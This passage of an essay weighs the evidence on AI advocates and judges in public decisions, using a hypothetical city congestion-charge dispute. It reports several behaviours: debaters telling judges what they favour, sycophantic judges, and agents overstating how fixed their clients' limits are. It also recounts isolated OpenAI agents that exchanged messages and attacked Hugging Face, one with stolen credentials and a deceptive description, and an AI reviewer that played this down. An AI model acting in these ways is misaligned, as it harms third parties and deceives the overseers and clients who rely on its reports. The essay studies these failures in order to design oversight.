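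Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied how debaters respond to a judge's values. They first asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer, and asked it to choose a side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would probably favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

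The description served only to test the debaters. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. It was more likely to side with a model defending its original view, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. In all but one pairing of models, the judge also favoured whichever side spoke second.

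In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. Another possibility is that one side of some dilemmas is easier to defend.

Advocates who can't switch sides to please a judge can still change the values they appeal to. The residents' system might stress time savings to one council member and the effects on bus passengers to another. Both arguments could be sound, but the system shouldn't give losses to low-income people double weight for one reader and equal weight for the next. To prevent this, the council could require each side to file one statement of its value premises for all readers.

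Neither experiment tested a rule about value premises, and both used models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have compared the same debates with and without a requirement to state value premises, so the case for the rule rests on reasoning and on the small science-court trials. A direct test would be fairly simple. Before a debate about a policy with known effects, researchers could ask people how they weigh the competing values, then count how often their verdicts matched those weights. This would measure judges' accuracy even when no single answer is correct for everyone.

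### Vague and insincere premises

A premise such as "fairness matters" doesn't constrain anyone, because it is compatible with any weight. An opponent can make it more precise by asking about a simple case. Would the retailers' system support a plan that costs low-income drivers 2 million and saves everyone else 3 million? If so, it must weight low-income drivers' costs at less than 1.5 times everyone else's savings; otherwise, the weight must be at least 1.5. Mazur's power-line trial suggests that such pressure works on factual claims, since the scientists rewrote their vague statements once their opponents objected. The system should answer before anyone calculates the totals, or it can choose whichever weight gives the result its client wants.

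The retailers may also state a premise that they don't believe. They are worried about sales, but giving double weight to low-income drivers' losses defeats the congestion charge, so their system has a strong reason to argue for it. The residents' system could test whether the retailers believe the premise by applying it to a different policy. Suppose the retailers support replacing bus lanes with parking, which would cost low-income bus passengers 5 million and benefit everyone else by 8 million. With double weight, that plan has a net loss of 2 million. The retailers can't consistently support it and also reject the congestion charge by arguing that losses to poor people count double.

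But showing that the retailers are insincere doesn't refute their argument, because the charge still fails if low-income losses count double. The council member should use their own weight for those losses, and needs to know only whether it is above or below the break-even point of 1.83. An analysis can report the break-even point without relying on anyone's stated values, so that figure is probably more useful than a statement of what each side claims to believe.

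When several premises are in dispute, the break-even point for one depends on the values chosen for the others. For example, the analysis values 4 million saved hours at 7 each, and a different value per hour would change the break-even weight.

| Value of an hour | Charge passes if low-income losses have a weight below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 2.50 |

A council member with a weight of 1.5 would reject the charge in the first row and accept it in the other two. The two systems could agree on this table even if they agreed on neither premise.

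A table like this covers only the premises somebody thought to include. If both systems count gains and losses only for city residents, commuters from outside have a weight of zero, and neither client has a reason to mention it.

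## Evidence from courts, hired experts and AI advocates in use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers assigned the sides. In a court or a negotiation, the parties have something to lose and hire people or systems to win for them. That is closer to the council member's situation, but there is rarely a known correct answer to compare the outcome with.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

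In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments comparing *adversarial* procedure, in which each side finds and presents its own evidence, with *inquisitorial* procedure, in which a neutral official investigates. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) collects these experiments.

One experiment tested whether opposing presentations reduce the influence of a judge's prior expectations. Students decided an invented assault case in which the defendant pleaded self-defence. Some had first read about other cases that led them to expect guilt. This expectation influenced verdicts less when two opposing presenters gave the evidence than when one person gave all of it. The experiment measured bias but could not measure accuracy, because the invented case had no true verdict.

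In another study, law students gathered facts at a cost. Students who worked as advocates and began with unfavourable facts searched harder than neutral investigators, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates would later predict. But most of the extra searching was for the weaker side, so the record the judge saw looked more balanced than the real mix of facts. The researchers knew that mix, so this result does concern truth-finding.

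The same thing could happen in the congestion dispute. Suppose there are 40 findings about congestion charges, 30 favourable and 10 unfavourable. A neutral investigator who reports 12 typical findings will show the council member nine favourable and three unfavourable. Two opposing advocates, each limited to six findings, will show six of each, which can make lopsided evidence look even. The council member should therefore also ask each side what share of all the findings supports it, and let the other side dispute the answer.

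Thibaut and Walker are best known for their results on perceived fairness. People accused of cheating in a business game were more satisfied with an adversarial hearing than with an inquisitorial one, even when they lost. This is a reason to let the retailers reply to the residents' analysis, but it isn't evidence that the reply will make the verdict more accurate. Their *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) recommends giving control to the parties when they are dividing gains and losses, and to a neutral decision-maker when the aim is to establish the truth.

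On that view, an independent reviewer should check the traffic figures, and the advocates should argue about who bears the cost. The economic models give more support to using advocates on questions of fact, but mainly where the parties hold evidence that a neutral reviewer can't get, such as the shops' sales figures.

### Experts who know which side hired them

A party's expert is supposed to give the same opinion whichever side pays. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts do in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same files on sex offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender's risk with two standard tools.

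Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The gap was generally wider on the tool that left more to the expert's judgement.

Because the files were the same and the researchers assigned the sides, the difference must come from the experts' beliefs about which side had hired them. The difference is probably larger in real cases, since lawyers can also choose experts whose views suit them. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Averaging two opposed experts' scores gives the right answer only if they err by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true score is 20 and the experts say 24 and 19, the average is 21.5.

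The residents' group could have a fresh copy of its AI system estimate the time savings without telling it who the client is or what conclusion the client wants, and publish that estimate next to the advocate's. This remedy is easy with an AI system but harder with a human expert, who usually knows who is paying.

### Model judges and the stronger debater

Suttle reports in *Judge Dread?* that courts and agencies in several countries are piloting or using language models to support decisions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much a language model's verdict depends on who is arguing. They used 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases.

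Each debater argued a randomly assigned side, so each would win about half the time if only the merits of the cases mattered. The stronger debater typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest debater faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The table shows four of the judges. The last column comes from a separate test in which a judge first decided a case without reading any arguments and then read only an argument for the opposite verdict.

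| Judge | Strongest debater beats weakest | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

As a rough model, suppose the choice of debater completely decides some verdicts and doesn't affect the others. The stronger debater then wins all of the first group and half of the second. On this model, a win rate of 73% means the choice of debater decided 46% of the verdicts, and a win rate of 90% means it decided 80%.

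GPT-5-nano changed more than half its verdicts when the arguments came in the other order, and a single unopposed argument usually changed its verdict, even though it appeared to be the judge that skilled debaters influenced least. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the smallest models resisted the stronger debater partly because they couldn't tell which argument was stronger. The measure of influence doesn't distinguish this from independent judgment, since a judge that chose verdicts at random would also score as perfectly independent.

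The merits of the case affected the outcome as well as the debater's strength, since most judges significantly favoured one party in more than half of the cases, whoever argued for it. Some of the stronger debater's advantage also came from better legal points. When two copies of the same model argued against each other and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case, the informed copy won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin. Style or other features probably mattered too, because two law graduates who compared the debaters' arguments did not rank GPT-4o last, whereas the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are not a very reliable standard either.

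The cases were deliberately chosen to be hard, and a skilled debater should have less influence when the law is clear. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges, who may also favour the better lawyer. They couldn't tell whether the stronger arguments led to better decisions, because none of the cases had an agreed answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time, instead of 11%, when the one-sided argument arrived as a reply to its own verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A council that uses a model judge should therefore not let the losing party argue alone with the judge after the verdict.

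### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Human judges face a different problem, because an AI advocate may be more persuasive than any person who could argue against it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the views of participants in the United Kingdom through written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

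The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and conversations with AI raised it by 21.3 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

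AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

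A retailer who answers the residents' AI system in person is therefore at a disadvantage with the council member, even with the better case. The council member's feeling of having learned a lot is also a poor guide to whether the information was true. A limit on length and a pause between messages would help the retailer. A delay before the vote might help too, because the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. The researchers didn't test a shorter delay.

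The AI faced no opponent in these conversations, so they don't show how far an AI advocate could mislead a judge who hears both sides. *This House Debates AI* (2026) comes closer to testing this. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, debated experienced human debaters in front of raters. It won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most measures of substance. Facing opponents may have narrowed the gap between the AI and humans, but using a weaker model may have done so too.

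### When one side has the better system

If both sides use AI, the party with the better model may still win more. Most evidence from real stakes comes from bargaining. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a parallel experiment, unknown to the participants, in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. Those with Opus got objectively better outcomes, and those with Haiku didn't notice they were losing out.

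*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that, in simulated consumer markets, buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than they would have if both sides had strong agents. That is a small loss on one purchase, but in a close yes-or-no vote, such as one on a congestion charge, the side with the weaker agent can lose entirely because its arguments are slightly less convincing.

A better model may also misrepresent its client. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents in negotiations were more likely to present flexible preferences as fixed limits when a user was included. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Such exaggeration was almost unrelated to how good a deal the agent got. The retailers should approve their system's statement of value premises before the council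 member sees it, since the system may have overstated how rigid their position is.

Giving both sides equal budgets for computing and searching isn't enough to make them evenly matched, because a better model can do more with the same budget. Budgets do matter: in *How good are slop vestigators*, which tested how well models could reproduce a published human investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours, though some models did worse with more time. Equal length limits aren't enough either. The debaters in Suttle and Lillis's experiment all had the same 300-word limit, and the strongest still beat the weakest nine times in ten before some judges.

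Requiring both sides to use the same model, as in the original proposal for debate, removes the difference in ability but not differences in what the clients know. In the pairings where only one of two identical debaters had a summary of the real arguments, the informed copy won up to 68% of the time. A shared model also brings back the risks of shared blind spots and collusion, and it gives the supplier more power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access.

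Public funding could provide a system for a group that can't afford one, as many courts already pay for poor defendants' lawyers. It could also pay for a third advocate for the commuters from outside the city. But the funded system needs to be about as good as the one the richer side buys, and *Project Deal* suggests that people may not notice when the system representing them is worse. So the council would have to test the systems against each other instead of waiting for complaints.

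AI also allows a test that would be very expensive with human lawyers. The council could rerun the debate with the models swapped, so that the retailers' model argues for the charge and the residents' model argues against it, each with the other client's evidence. If the verdict stays the same, the difference between the models probably didn't decide it. If the stronger model wins both times, the council member should set the verdict aside and look at the disputed evidence directly. This applies Suttle and Lillis's method to a single case, though the council would need to repeat the test a few times to rule out chance.

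### Whether the judge prefers its own work

A model acting as judge may favor its own output. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If such a model judged the congestion dispute, a shopkeeper who wrote the reply without AI could lose to a worse reply written by that same model.

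The council could choose a judge from a different developer than either advocate's model, or have all the advocates use one model so that any preference the judge has for its style helps them equally. Neither option protects the shopkeeper. A commenter on *How good are slop vestigators* suggested having another model paraphrase AI messages so that a model couldn't recognise its own style. The council could do this to both sides' arguments, provided the paraphrase left quotations and figures unchanged.

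AI models might also be loyal to their own developer, but the same test found no statistically significant sign of this. It used records of AI agents that had communicated through an obscure German wiki. The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to attribute them to an AI company. The OpenAI models were still reluctant when the researchers changed the records to point to Anthropic, though they may have recognised the writing style despite the changed names.

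### An investigation with no opposing system

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had to rely on AI analysis in a 2026 investigation. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to roughly 10,000 novels.

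No team could read that much in six days, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the records and write reports, which came to well over a thousand pages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators tried to check the work by hand, but the extracts were hard to understand without their context and the reports often didn't highlight the most important findings. They had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

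The checks worked best where the investigators had something definite to compare with. They checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. They tested their reconstructed times against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Interpretations were harder to check. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data for an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators overlooked these errors for some time and expect that others remain.

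The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

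The second analyst was an additional reviewer but not an opponent. It ran on the same model as the first, and nobody had given it an incentive to find the first account too lenient. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of those involved in the attack, which made it a poor choice for a neutral analyst. METR found no specific case of lying but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI came closest to being an opposing party, giving feedback on the report that led METR to make corrections. But OpenAI had an interest in showing that the incident was less serious, and METR acknowledges that its wish to keep companies cooperating affected some of its judgement calls. A system working for Hugging Face would have had the opposite interest and good reason to point out the misleading description of the malicious code. But it would have needed OpenAI's confidential transcripts, which OpenAI might have refused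 to share with the company its agents had attacked. An independent body could hold the transcripts and run a critic for Hugging Face without giving the company a copy.

METR still thinks the AI analysts were worth using, because it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them. But it knows which errors it caught, not how many it missed. *How good are slop vestigators* tried to measure this on the wiki incident by using the human report as an answer key. The best model averaged 51.5%. That score understates a model's performance when it finds something true that the human investigators missed, and it may overstate how well models would do in a real investigation. As one commenter pointed out, much of METR's work was noticing that records were missing and asking for them, while the test gave models a fixed set of files.

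Measuring agreement between reviewers can't replace checking their answers against known correct ones. Suppose two reviewers give the same answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is probably right about 89% of the time. But they could also both be right on 50% of the questions, both wrong on 30%, and disagree on the rest. Each would then be right only 60% of the time, with the same 80% agreement. Planting known errors in the material would give a better estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, provided the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

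Court records have the same limitation. They show who won, how satisfied the parties were and how often appeals succeeded, but not how often the original verdict was right. The cases that reach a verdict are also unrepresentative, because parties tend to settle the clear ones.

Traffic counts taken after the council adopts a congestion charge would help show whether it was a good idea, but the city won't have those counts if the council rejects the charge. A record of past debates would therefore show when an advocate had persuaded the council to adopt a bad charge, but seldom when one had persuaded it to reject a good one.
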